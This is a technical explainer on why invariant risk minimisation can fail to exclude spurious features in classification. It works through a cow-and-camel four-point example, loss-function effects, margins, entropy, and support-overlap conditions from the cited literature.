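# Why invariant risk minimisation can fail for classification: the role of margins and feature entropy

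## Background: environments, invariant features and the IRM objective

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a machine-learning model on data from several sources so that it relies on cues that work the same way in every source and ignores the rest. The usual example is a classifier that distinguishes pictures of cows from pictures of camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a classifier can label nearly all its training pictures correctly by checking whether the ground is green or beige, but it then fails on a picture of a cow on a beach.

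Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed the method in *Invariant Risk Minimization* and introduced it with this thought experiment. Later papers sometimes report the thought experiment as a finding of Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, but they trained no cow-camel classifier. They ran photographs of cows through an existing commercial image tagger, which labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with confidence 0.99, found no animal in one beach picture, and labelled another only "mammal". In their main experiment, which used automatic wildlife cameras, a classifier's error rate rose from 19% at camera locations in its training data to 41% at new ones.

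Making models larger has not solved the problem. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models that match images with text. One test used cars pasted onto city or country backgrounds next to misleading objects. A model's size correlated well with its accuracy on ordinary images (0.68) but hardly at all with its accuracy on the group of car images where it did worst (0.05).

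### Environments and the worst case

An environment is a source of data with its own joint distribution $P(X^e, Y^e)$ of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$, where $e$ indexes the environment. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, give the example of photographs from Ireland, where most cows stand on grass, and from India, where many more stand in city streets. In the original version of the example, 80% of the cows in one country's pictures are on green pasture and 90% in another's. If each country supplies as many camels as cows, and its camels stand on sand as often as its cows stand on grass, then a picture with grass in it shows a cow with probability 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second. The link between grass and cows is strong in both countries, but its strength differs, which suggests that the background is an unsafe cue.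 Pooling and shuffling the two sets of pictures hides this difference.

An invariant feature, such as the shape of the animal, has the same relation to the label in every environment. A spurious feature, such as the background, helps to predict the label in training, but its relation to the label can change. Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, express this with conditional probabilities, where $P(Y^e \mid Z^e_{\text{inv}})$ is identical for every environment $e$, while $P(Y^e \mid Z^e_{\text{spu}})$ may vary. The distribution of the invariant feature itself can also differ between environments. One country may have more calves than another, as long as a given shape goes with the same label in both. The model receives pixels rather than these features, and theoretical work usually represents the pixels as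 a scrambled mixture $X = S(Z_{\text{inv}}, Z_{\text{spu}})$ for some fixed map $S$.

Training uses a set of environments $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$, and the model should work in a larger set $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ that includes unseen ones. The risk $R^e(f)$ of a predictor $f$ is its average loss in environment $e$, that is, $R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)]$ for a loss function $\ell$ that scores single predictions. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation means low risk in the worst environment of the set:

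$$\min_f \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}} R^e(f).$$

This problem cannot be solved without restricting $\mathcal{E}_{all}$. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) point out in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that the set could otherwise contain an environment in which every label is the opposite of the model's output. The usual restriction is that the relation between the invariant features and the label stays fixed, while nearly everything else may change.

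That restriction is also the reason why a classifier that uses only invariant features is the target. An example from Arjovsky and colleagues, with a number to predict instead of a class, makes the argument concrete. Let $X_1$ be a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ an effect of it:

$$X_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + \mathcal{N}(0, 1).$$

The value of $\sigma^2$ depends on the environment. The best linear rule from $X_1$ alone is $\hat{Y} = X_1$, whatever $\sigma^2$ is. The best linear rule from both inputs puts weight $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_2$, so the weights are 0.09 and 0.91 when $\sigma^2 = 10$, and 0.05 and 0.95 when $\sigma^2 = 20$. Using both inputs is far more accurate in training, with a mean squared error of 0.91 at $\sigma^2 = 10$, against 10 for the rule from $X_1$ alone. But $\mathcal{E}_{all}$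 also includes an environment where $X_2$ is set to one million. In that environment, the two-input rule fitted at $\sigma^2 = 10$ is off by roughly 900,000, while $\hat{Y} = X_1$ is as accurate as before.

Requiring invariance can therefore reduce accuracy within an environment. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) defines the optimal invariant predictor as the one that makes the best possible use of all the invariant features and uses no others. The Bayes classifier, which is the most accurate classifier for a given environment, also uses any information the spurious features provide there.

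### Four loss functions

Which classifier is best depends on the loss. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ for a cow and $-1$ for a camel, and let the model output a real-valued score $s$ whose sign is the prediction. When the prediction is correct, the product $ys$ is positive and grows with the model's confidence.

| Loss | Formula | $ys = 3$ | $ys = 1$ | $ys = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 1 if $ys \le 0$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
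| Logistic | $\log(1 + e^{-ys})$ | 0.05 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| Exponential | $e^{-ys}$ | 0.05 | 0.37 | 2.72 |
| Squared | $\tfrac{1}{2}(s - y)^2$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The 0-1 loss counts mistakes and ignores confidence. It is the natural measure of a classifier, but it is flat almost everywhere, so gradient-based training needs a substitute. The logistic loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-loss, is the common choice. It never reaches zero, and a model that already labels every training example correctly can still lower it by inflating its scores. The exponential loss behaves similarly and is easier to analyse. The squared loss, standard in regression, punishes a score of 3 for a cow as heavily as a score of $-1$. (Some authors leave out the factor of one half.)

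Two models can have almost the same loss but differ in accuracy. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) compares a model that gives the correct class a probability of 0.51 with one that gives it 0.49. Their log-losses are 0.67 and 0.71, but only the first model predicts the correct class.

### From ERM to IRM

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the standard way to train. It minimises the average training loss over the pooled environments, which, when each environment counts equally, amounts to

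$$\min_f \; \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(f).$$

Nothing in this objective separates a stable cue from an unstable one. IRM splits the predictor into two parts: a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns those features into a prediction. The whole predictor is $w \circ \Phi$, meaning "first $\Phi$, then $w$". The objective has two levels:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that} \quad R^e(w \circ \Phi) \le R^e(v \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every classifier } v \text{ and every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}.$$

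The outer level is ERM again. The inner level adds the constraint that, with $\Phi$ fixed, no classifier $v$ may have a lower risk than $w$ in any training environment. A pair $(\Phi, w)$ that meets this constraint is an invariant predictor.

In the cow example, suppose that $\Phi$ keeps only the colour of the ground. Under the logistic loss, the best score for grass is the log-odds of a cow, which is $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ in the first country and $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ in the second. No single $w$ produces both scores, so the constraint excludes this representation. If $\Phi$ keeps only the animal's shape, the same $w$ is best in both countries. A representation that keeps nothing also meets the constraint here, but the outer level rejects it because it predicts badly. Whether the constraint excludes the background depends on the loss. Under the 0-1 loss, the best rule for the colour of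 the ground is "grass means cow" in both countries, so the constraint allows a representation that keeps only this colour.

Kamath and colleagues worked out the predictors that ERM and IRM produce in a small case with two binary features. One feature agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. The other agrees 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments, but 10% of the time at test. Under the squared loss, ERM's predictions follow the second feature and are wrong on 90% of test cases, with a loss of 0.985. IRM's predictions follow the first feature, with a loss of 0.375 in both training and test.

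Solving the two-level problem directly is impractical, because each constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalised version, IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0} \, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the entire predictor and outputs the score. The classifier $w$ is a single number, fixed at 1.0 during training, that multiplies the score. $\nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}$ is the derivative of the risk with respect to $w$, taken at 1.0. If it is not zero, scaling all the scores up or down would lower the loss in environment $e$, so 1.0 is not the best classifier there. The penalty is the sum of the squared derivatives over environments, and $\lambda \ge 0$ sets its weight against the ordinary loss, with $\lambda = 0$ giving ERM.

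In the cow example, let the model output $+s$ for grass and $-s$ for sand, and let $p$ be the probability that this answer is right in a given country. For the logistic loss, the derivative in the penalty is $s\,(\rho(s) - p)$, where $\rho(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ is the probability that corresponds to score $s$. The pooled data have $p = 0.85$, so the score with the lowest pooled loss is $s = \log(0.85/0.15) = 1.73$. The derivative is then $1.73 \times 0.05 = 0.087$ in the first country and $-0.087$ in the second, and the penalty is the sum of their squares, 0.015. Both derivatives are zero only when $s = 0$. The penalty is small compared with the logistic loss, which totals about 0.85 over the two countries, so $\lambda$ has to be large to discourage the model from using the background.

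A fixed multiplier is a weaker test than the full constraint because it checks only one way of improving the classifier. Kamath and colleagues found a case where this matters. One feature agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment, while the other agrees 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% at test. The squared loss at test is 0.18 for full IRM and 0.28 for ERM, which has no constraint. The fixed-multiplier version has a loss of 0.38 when its constraint is enforced exactly.

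### What IRM promised for regression

The case for IRM rests largely on a theorem about linear regression. Suppose the label is a fixed linear function of the invariant features plus noise that is independent of them, and the input is a linear scrambling of invariant and spurious features. In Ahuja and colleagues' informal version, if there are more than $2d$ training environments, where $d$ is the dimension of the input, and they differ enough from one another, every IRM solution with a non-trivial representation solves the worst-case problem. Its squared error in any environment is at most the largest variance the noise can have. This holds even if the features take values at test time that never occurred in training.

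The number of environments matters because each sufficiently different one removes a degree of freedom from the set of predictors that meet the constraint. Splitting one dataset at random does not help, because both halves follow the same distribution. For an input with 100 dimensions, the theorem requires more than 200 environments, and for a photograph it requires far more than anyone could collect. Arjovsky and colleagues called this requirement pessimistic, because two environments were often enough in their experiments. They had no theorem for non-linear representations.

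Rosenfeld and colleagues proved a counterpart for a linear classification model in which each class has normally distributed features. In this model, IRM finds the optimal invariant predictor if there are more training environments than spurious feature dimensions, and otherwise relies on spurious features. Results in practice are mixed. Lopez-Paz, who co-proposed IRM, judges that there has been limited evidence that it outperforms ERM, but *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) reports clear gains in text classification with planted shortcuts whose strength differed between environments.

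### Fully and partially informative invariant features

Ahuja and colleagues traced part of this unevenness to how much information the invariant features contain about the label. Invariant features are fully informative if they contain all the information about the label that the input contains. Formally, the label is independent of the rest of the input given the invariant features. For example, when a person labels a photograph "cow" by looking at the animal, the grass has no influence on the answer. The features can be fully informative even if they don't determine the label with certainty. If the labeller makes mistakes on a random 5% of pictures, the background still adds no information about the label.

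Invariant features are partially informative when spurious features carry information about the label that the invariant features lack. For example, if the animal in a photograph is so blurred that the labeller relies on the surroundings, the background helps predict the label even after the animal's shape has been fully taken into account. The regression example above is also of this kind, since $X_2$ reveals part of the noise in $Y$.

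Ahuja and colleagues found that in classification, ERM and IRM can both fail under full information, even with infinitely many training environments, because many invariant predictors exist and most of them use spurious features. For linear regression, they consider full information harmless. In the dialogue that closes the original IRM paper, one of the two speakers argues that, with data from enough environments, ERM should be especially useful when some predictor makes no errors in any environment.

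### Margin and entropy

When several classifiers fit the training data equally well, two properties of the features help determine which one a training method returns. The first is the margin, the distance from the separating boundary to the nearest data point. For a linear boundary $w \cdot z = 0$ with $\|w\| = 1$, it is the smallest value of $y\,(w \cdot z)$ over the data. A feature's margin is the margin attainable using that feature alone. In an example by Deng and Jia, a feature takes the values $-4, -3, -2$ for one class and $2, 3, 4$ for the other. The best boundary is at 0, the nearest points are at $-2$ and $2$, and the margin is 2. Multiplying every value by ten raises the margin to 20, although the feature carries the same information. A feature that misclassifies some training examples, as the background does when a few cows stand on sand, has no positive margin by itself.

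The second property is entropy, which measures how widely probability is spread across a feature's values. For a discrete feature whose values have probabilities $p_i$, the Shannon entropy is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, in bits. If the six values above are equally likely, the entropy is $\log_2 6 = 2.58$ bits. A feature with two values has an entropy of 1 bit if they are equally likely and 0.47 bits if their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Multiplying the values by ten does not change the entropy, which depends only on the probabilities.

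For continuous features we use differential entropy, $h = -\int p(z) \log_2 p(z)\, dz$, where $p(z)$ is the probability density. A feature spread evenly over an interval of length $L$ has $h = \log_2 L$, which is 3 bits for length 8 and $-1$ bit for length one half. Unlike Shannon entropy, differential entropy depends on scale, so multiplying the feature by ten adds $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits. It also has no lower limit, since $h$ tends to $-\infty$ as the interval shrinks to zero.

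## Why many classifiers satisfy the invariance condition

When the invariant features determine the label, infinitely many classifiers can satisfy the IRM constraint, and nearly all of them use spurious features. This can happen even in a task with only four possible inputs.

### The four-point example

The task comes from *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020), in which Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur designed problems so easy that ordinary training should succeed. The invariant features determine the label and have the same distribution everywhere, the spurious feature takes only two values in training, and the invariant and spurious features are independent within each class. Ahuja and colleagues extended the simplest of these problems to several environments.

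Let $y = +1$ for a cow and $-1$ for a camel. Cows and camels are equally common. The invariant feature $x_{\text{inv}}$, the animal's shape, equals $y$. The spurious feature $x_{\text{spu}}$ is $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand, and it agrees with $y$ with probability $p$, which differs between environments. A linear classifier computes the score $s = w_{\text{inv}} x_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{spu}} x_{\text{spu}}$ and predicts its sign. Ahuja and colleagues code the features as 0 and 1, but coding them as $\pm 1$ only moves the classifier's boundary to the origin.

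| Picture | $x_{\text{inv}}$ | $x_{\text{spu}}$ | Probability | $ys$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | $+1$ | $+1$ | $p/2$ | $w_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{spu}}$ |
| Cow on sand | $+1$ | $-1$ | $(1-p)/2$ | $w_{\text{inv}} - w_{\text{spu}}$ |
| Camel on sand | $-1$ | $-1$ | $p/2$ | $w_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{spu}}$ |
| Camel on grass | $-1$ | $+1$ | $(1-p)/2$ | $w_{\text{inv}} - w_{\text{spu}}$ |

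A prediction is correct when $ys$ is positive. All four are correct exactly when $w_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{spu}}$ and $w_{\text{inv}} - w_{\text{spu}}$ are both positive, that is, when

$$w_{\text{inv}} > |w_{\text{spu}}|.$$

Every classifier that meets this inequality has zero error in every environment, so it is optimal in each one and is an invariant predictor under the 0-1 loss, with a representation that keeps both features. Each also has the lowest possible training error, so the outer level of the IRM problem does not rule any of them out, and ERM and IRM have the same set of solutions here. In the plane of weights, this set is a wedge that covers a quarter of all directions, and only one direction in it, $(1, 0)$, ignores the background.

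In this example, IRM still rules out a classifier that uses only the background. As in the earlier example with two countries, such a classifier satisfies the constraint under the 0-1 loss if $p$ is above one half everywhere, but its error is $1 - p$, so the outer level excludes it. ERM excludes it for the same reason. Neither method excludes classifiers that give the background some weight, as long as the animal's shape can outweigh it.

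The classifiers in the wedge agree on all four training inputs and differ only on other inputs. With weights $(1, 0.8)$, a cow on sand has a score of $0.2$. If a test picture showed a cow on a background with $x_{\text{spu}} = -2$, the score would be $-0.6$ and the prediction would be "camel". With weights $(1, 0)$, the prediction would still be "cow". The spurious weight is therefore harmless unless the test data can contain new backgrounds.

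The wedge also exists for non-binary features, and Ahuja and colleagues proved a general version for any number of features. Suppose a classifier using only the invariant features separates the classes with margin $c$, and the spurious feature vector has length at most $B$ in training. Adding a spurious weight vector of length at most $c/(2B)$ changes each training score by at most $c/2$, which is too little to move a point across the boundary, so all predictions on the training data stay the same. The proof requires only a positive margin and bounded spurious features, so separable classification problems of this kind always have infinitely many solutions that use spurious features.

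### Why more environments do not help

The error of a linear classifier in the four-point example is $p$ times its error on the pictures where background and label agree, plus $1 - p$ times its error on the others. Both errors are zero for classifiers in the wedge, so their total error is zero for every $p$. A new environment changes how often each of the four pictures occurs, but not which classifiers label them correctly. Adding an environment with $p = 0.1$, where most cows stand on sand, therefore rules out none of these classifiers, and adding infinitely many environments would not either.

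In linear regression, by contrast, an invariant predictor must satisfy an equation for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that for convex, differentiable losses, a linear predictor with weight vector $v$ is invariant exactly when $v \cdot \nabla R^e(v) = 0$ in every environment. Under the squared loss, the solutions for one environment form an ellipsoid, and the invariant predictors lie where all the ellipsoids intersect.

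The regression example from the background section shows how quickly this can narrow the choice. There $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$, $X_2$ is an effect of it, and the variance $\sigma^2$ depends on the environment. For weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ the condition works out to

$$v_1^2 + 2v_1v_2 + 2v_2^2 + \frac{v_2^2}{\sigma^2} = v_1 + 2v_2.$$

For a single value of $\sigma^2$, this equation describes an ellipse, so infinitely many predictors satisfy it. Only the term $v_2^2/\sigma^2$ depends on the environment, so a predictor can satisfy the equation in two environments with different variances only if $v_2 = 0$. The equation then reduces to $v_1^2 = v_1$, which has two solutions: $v_1 = 0$, the useless zero predictor, and $v_1 = 1$, the correct one.

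In the four-point example, the 0-1 loss produces inequalities rather than such an equation, and they are the same in every environment that contains all four pictures. Only an environment with new feature values could shrink the wedge. For instance, training pictures with $x_{\text{spu}} = \pm 2$ would narrow it to $w_{\text{inv}} > 2|w_{\text{spu}}|$, which is still an infinite set.

### How the loss changes the condition

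Huh and Baidya, in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), give a form of the invariance condition that makes its dependence on the loss easy to see. Take all the inputs in an environment that receive the same score $s$, and let $\mathbb{E}^e[y \mid s]$ be their average label. If the classifier on top of the representation may be any function, a predictor is invariant exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}^e[y \mid s] = g(s) \quad \text{for every score } s \text{ and every environment } e,$$

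where $g(s) = s$ for the squared loss and $g(s) = \tanh(s/2)$ for the logistic loss. Under the 0-1 loss it is enough that $s$ has the same sign as the average label.

For any classifier in the wedge, cows have positive scores and camels negative ones. Each score then belongs to one class only, and its average label is $+1$ or $-1$. The three losses therefore make different demands on the same classifiers:

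| Loss | Score needed for a cow | Weights in the wedge that meet the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | Any positive number | All of them |
| Squared | Exactly 1 | Only $(1, 0)$ |
| Logistic | Infinite | None that are finite |

Zero squared loss requires $w_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{spu}} = 1$ on the pictures where background and label agree, and $w_{\text{inv}} - w_{\text{spu}} = 1$ on the others. The only solution is $(1, 0)$. Since $p$ does not appear in either equation, this is the optimum in every environment, and ERM finds it from a single environment as long as all four pictures occur there.

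The squared loss also excludes most representations that mix the features. Suppose $\Phi$ outputs only the combined feature $z = x_{\text{inv}} + 0.8\,x_{\text{spu}}$, so that the classifier on top can choose nothing but a slope. The product $yz$ is 1.8 when the background agrees with the label and 0.2 when it does not. The slope with the lowest squared loss is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[yz]}{\mathbb{E}[z^2]} = \frac{1.8p + 0.2(1-p)}{3.24p + 0.04(1-p)},$$

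which is about 0.562 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.579 at $p = 0.7$. No single slope is best in both environments, so the constraint excludes this representation. Under the 0-1 loss every positive slope has zero error in both, and the constraint allows it.

Two mixtures of the features do satisfy the invariance condition under the squared loss. For $z = x_{\text{inv}} + x_{\text{spu}}$, the best slope is $\tfrac{1}{2}$ for every $p$, because $z$ is zero whenever the features disagree and the slope can't affect the prediction there. The best slope for $x_{\text{inv}} - x_{\text{spu}}$ is also $\tfrac{1}{2}$ for every $p$. Given two environments with different $p$, the only other linear invariant predictors are $(1, 0)$ and the zero predictor. The outer level selects $(1, 0)$ because it is the only one of the four with zero loss. The predictor with weights $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2})$, for example,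 has a loss of 0.05 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.15 at $p = 0.7$.

### The logistic loss has no finite optimum

Under the logistic loss, no classifier in the wedge satisfies the condition in its literal form. Any such classifier can lower the loss further by scaling up its scores, so no finite weights are optimal. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to the scale of the weights to zero in two environments with different $p$ leaves only the weights $(0, 0)$, which give a classifier that outputs 0 for every picture.

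We can still compare the loss as the weights grow. The values below are for $p = 0.9$, with $t$ as the common multiplier.

| Weights | $t = 1$ | $t = 10$ | $t = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t \cdot (1, 0)$ | 0.313 | 0.000045 | $2 \times 10^{-22}$ |
| $t \cdot (1, 0.8)$ | 0.197 | 0.013 | 0.0000045 |
| $t \cdot (0.8, 1)$ | 0.217 | 0.213 | 1.000 |

The weights $(0.8, 1)$ lie outside the wedge and misclassify cows on sand, so their loss eventually rises without limit. The losses of the other two tend to zero, as they do for every direction inside the wedge and every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. In the limit, the logistic loss therefore permits the same set of directions as the 0-1 loss, though the loss falls faster for some directions than for others. At $t = 1$ the classifier that uses the background has the lower loss of the two, because it gives higher scores to the 90% of pictures where the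 background agrees with the label. By $t = 10$ it has the higher loss, because the remaining 10% dominate its loss.

Noise in the invariant feature restores a finite optimum. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) considers a version of the task in which $x_{\text{inv}}$ disagrees with the label with probability $\alpha$. Building on a result by Kamath and colleagues, it gives the weight of the one useful invariant predictor as $1 - 2\alpha$ under the squared loss and $\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$ under the logistic loss. At $\alpha = 0.25$ the weights are 0.5 and 1.10, and at $\alpha = 0.001$ they are 0.998 and 6.91. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the squared-loss weight approaches 1, while the logistic weight grows without limit.

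Kamath and colleagues found that, at 5% noise and under the logistic loss, only the zero predictor and a predictor with weight 2.94 on $x_{\text{inv}}$ and none on $x_{\text{spu}}$ satisfy the full condition. Two more predictors satisfy the fixed-multiplier condition of IRMv1, with weights of about $+2.04$ and $-2.04$ on the spurious feature. Huh and Baidya attribute such extra solutions to restricting the classifier to rescaling the score. The condition then compares averages over all scores, and these averages themselves change with the environment.

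### Why full information settles regression but not classification

If the invariant features are fully informative, the average label given the whole input depends only on those features and is the same function in every environment. Regression under the squared loss estimates this function. If $X_2$ in the regression example were a noisy copy of $X_1$ rather than an effect of $Y$, it would add no information about $Y$ once $X_1$ is known, and the least-squares weights would be $(1, 0)$ for every $\sigma^2$. ERM would then be right without the invariance constraint. Each data point gives, on average, an equation in the weights, and enough different points determine all the weights. Because the function is linear, the same weights stay correct far outside the training range.

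A class label only indicates which side of the boundary a point lies on, so each labelled point gives a strict inequality. If a boundary satisfies a finite set of these inequalities, so does every boundary close enough to it. The labels therefore do not determine the weights, and adding environments with the same inputs does not change this.

Training a classifier with the squared loss works in the four-point example because the labels $\pm 1$ are a linear function of $x_{\text{inv}}$, but it is not a general remedy. Suppose $x_{\text{inv}}$ is $y$ or $3y$ with equal probability, independently of the background, as if some animals were easier to recognise than others. The invariant feature still determines the label, but the best least-squares weights are now about $(0.30, 0.33)$ at $p = 0.9$ and $(0.39, 0.09)$ at $p = 0.7$. A linear score cannot equal 1 for both kinds of cow, and using the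 background reduces the squared error. At $p = 0.9$ the resulting classifier even mislabels the less recognisable cows on sand, although a perfect linear classifier exists. Linear regression theorems rule out this problem by assuming that the target is linear in the invariant features.

The classification model of Ahuja and colleagues allows label noise, which flips each label with a fixed probability $q$ below one half, independently of the features. Under the 0-1 loss, every classifier in the wedge is still optimal, with an error of $q$. Under the logistic loss with unlimited data, however, the noise gives the four-point example a unique optimum, with weight $\log\frac{1-q}{q}$ on $x_{\text{inv}}$ and zero on $x_{\text{spu}}$. The ambiguity thus depends on the loss as well as on the information in the features. With the two-sized feature from the previous paragraph, the best linear classifier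 under the logistic loss again gives the background positive weight.

Unlimited data is a strong assumption, however. A large model can fit a finite training set perfectly, flipped labels included, which makes the training data separable again. In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) studied a model in which each input is a normally distributed vector with more dimensions than there are training examples. It contains a core signal, which is the same in both training environments, and a spurious signal, whose strength and sign can vary. They proved that, for suitable signal strengths, a classifier exists that separates the training data and hardly uses the spurious signal, but no learning rule can reliably find it. With probability at least 99%, any rule that separates the data with a positive margin returns a classifier whose worst-case error is at least one half. In the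 same setting, a two-stage method that does not require separating the training data reaches a worst-case error as low as desired.

Wald and colleagues' result is stronger than the wedge because it rules out every method that fits the training data perfectly, whatever penalty it uses. It also concerns a somewhat different problem, since in their model the spurious signal carries information about the label that the core signal lacks. For balanced environments and small margins, the proof requires the spurious signal to be sufficiently stronger than the core signal.

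### Theorems with one loss, experiments with another

Ahuja and colleagues use the 0-1 loss in all their classification theorems except one about training speed. Their experiments on the linear unit tests (a set of small synthetic problems) and on coloured images of handwritten digits use cross-entropy, which is the logistic loss when there are two classes. The difference in loss affects what "ERM and IRM fail" means.

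In the theorems, a method fails if any of its optimal solutions makes errors in some permitted environment. The theorems do not determine which solution training returns, whereas an experiment measures the error of the one classifier that training returned. The theorems are therefore compatible with a low test error and do not imply a high one. In the four-point example, ERM fails by the theorems' standard if new background values can occur. However, gradient descent on the logistic loss, if run long enough, approaches the direction with the largest margin, $(1, 0)$, although Nagarajan and colleagues found that it does so extremely slowly.

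The gap between the theorems and the experiments is even wider for IRM, because the theorems concern the exact constraint, while the experiments use the IRMv1 penalty, which cannot work with the flat 0-1 loss. If IRM does badly in an experiment, the cause could be the ambiguity of the constraint, the weakness of the penalty or the path training took. The theorems establish only that the ambiguity can cause failure, even with perfect optimisation and any number of environments.

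## What training and test data must share

Whether a classifier that uses the background makes errors depends on which pictures can occur at test time. Ahuja and colleagues worked out the conditions for a general linear model. These conditions concern the support of the features, which is the set of values they can take, not how often each value occurs.

### The linear classification model

Each input comes from a vector $Z_{\text{inv}}$ of $m$ invariant features and a vector $Z_{\text{spu}}$ of spurious features. With labels coded as $\pm 1$, the model is

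$$Y^e = N^e \cdot \operatorname{sgn}(w^*_{\text{inv}} \cdot Z^e_{\text{inv}}), \qquad X^e = S(Z^e_{\text{inv}}, Z^e_{\text{spu}}).$$

The unit vector $w^*_{\text{inv}}$ defines a hyperplane through the origin, and the label depends on which side the invariant features lie. The noise $N^e$ flips the label with probability $q < \tfrac{1}{2}$, independently of all the features, so the invariant features are fully informative. The invertible matrix $S$ mixes the invariant and spurious features into the input $X$ without losing any information. The learner receives only $X$ and the label $Y$. The hyperplane, $q$ and $S$ are the same in every environment, but the distribution of the features can change in any way.

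If every environment that fits the model can occur at test time, only the labelling rule $\operatorname{sgn}(w^*_{\text{inv}} \cdot z_{\text{inv}})$ solves the worst-case problem. Its error is exactly $q$ in every environment, and no classifier can have a lower error in any of them. A classifier that disagrees with the rule at even one point has an error of $1 - q$ in an environment where only that point occurs. At $q = 0.05$, that is 95% instead of 5%. For continuous features, an environment restricted to a small region around the point has the same effect.

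### Why no algorithm can guarantee success

Ahuja and colleagues proved that no deterministic algorithm is guaranteed to find this rule if, in the training data, the invariant features are bounded and the hyperplane strictly separates them, with every point at least some distance $c > 0$ from it. The result holds for any number of training environments and any amount of data.

Suppose, for example, that the training cows have invariant features $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, and the camels have $(-2, -1)$ and $(-1, -2)$. If the true rule is $w^*_{\text{inv}} = (0.6, 0.8)$, the cows score 2.0 and 2.2. If it is $(0.8, 0.6)$, they score 2.2 and 2.0. The camels' scores are negative under both rules, so both rules give the same training labels. But the point $(-1, 1)$ scores $0.2$ under the first rule and $-0.2$ under the second, so the first labels it "cow" and the second "camel". An algorithm gets the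 same training data whichever rule is true, so it returns the same classifier, which must be wrong at $(-1, 1)$ under one of the rules. Even a random guess there would be wrong at least half the time under one of them.

The general proof tilts the hyperplane slightly, using the same bound as the earlier argument for adding a spurious weight. If no invariant feature vector in training is longer than $B$, adding a vector of length at most $c/(2B)$ to $w^*_{\text{inv}}$ moves no training point across the boundary. In the example, $c = 2$ and $B = \sqrt{5}$, so the tilt can have length up to about 0.45, and the tilt from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0.8, 0.6)$ has length 0.28. Infinitely many hyperplanes therefore fit the training data, and any two of them classify some points differently, so the algorithm's output can be correct for at most one of them.

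The gap between the classes makes the training task easy, but it also leaves the rule undetermined. If training points came arbitrarily close to the hyperplane in every direction along it, even a small tilt would mislabel some of them.

The proof needs at least two invariant features, because with only one, a boundary known to be at zero cannot be tilted. Ahuja and colleagues also apply the theorem to the four-point example, which has a single invariant feature, but this also requires assuming that the learner does not know where the boundary lies, so that an animal with $x_{\text{inv}} = 0.3$ could be on either side.

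Linear regression does not require the test data to lie in the same region as the training data. In IRM's regression theorem, the condition on the training environments restricts only averages of products of the features and the noise. Ahuja and colleagues show that training data from a bounded region can meet this condition, and the test data can then lie anywhere.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, prove a more general impossibility result that doesn't involve linear rules or probabilities. Their learner gets the correct labels for a finite region of an infinite set of inputs and knows a list of candidate rules that includes the true one. If the list has more than two rules, no fixed size of training region is enough to identify the true rule for every choice of region. Among any three yes-or-no rules, at least two agree on each input. There are only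 three pairs of rules but infinitely many inputs, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. If the training region is chosen from those inputs, the learner can't tell the two rules apart, however large the region is. A short list of candidate rules therefore doesn't protect the learner from an unlucky split between training and test data.

### When ERM and IRM succeed

To avoid the impossibility result, Ahuja and colleagues assume support overlap for the invariant features, meaning that every value they take at test time also occurs in some training environment. Two rules that use only invariant features and agree on all the training data then also agree on all the test data. This leaves the spurious features, which they assume are bounded in training. Under the 0-1 loss, the outcome depends on what happens to them at test time:

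- If every combination of invariant and spurious values in the test data also occurs in training, both ERM and IRM solve the worst-case problem.
- If the spurious features can take arbitrary new values, both fail.

The labelling rule has an error of $q$ in every training environment and no classifier does better, so every solution of ERM or IRM also has an error of $q$ there. Such a solution must agree with the labelling rule on every combination that occurs in training, apart from a set of probability zero. If the test data contain no other combinations, its test error is also $q$, even if it gives weight to the background.

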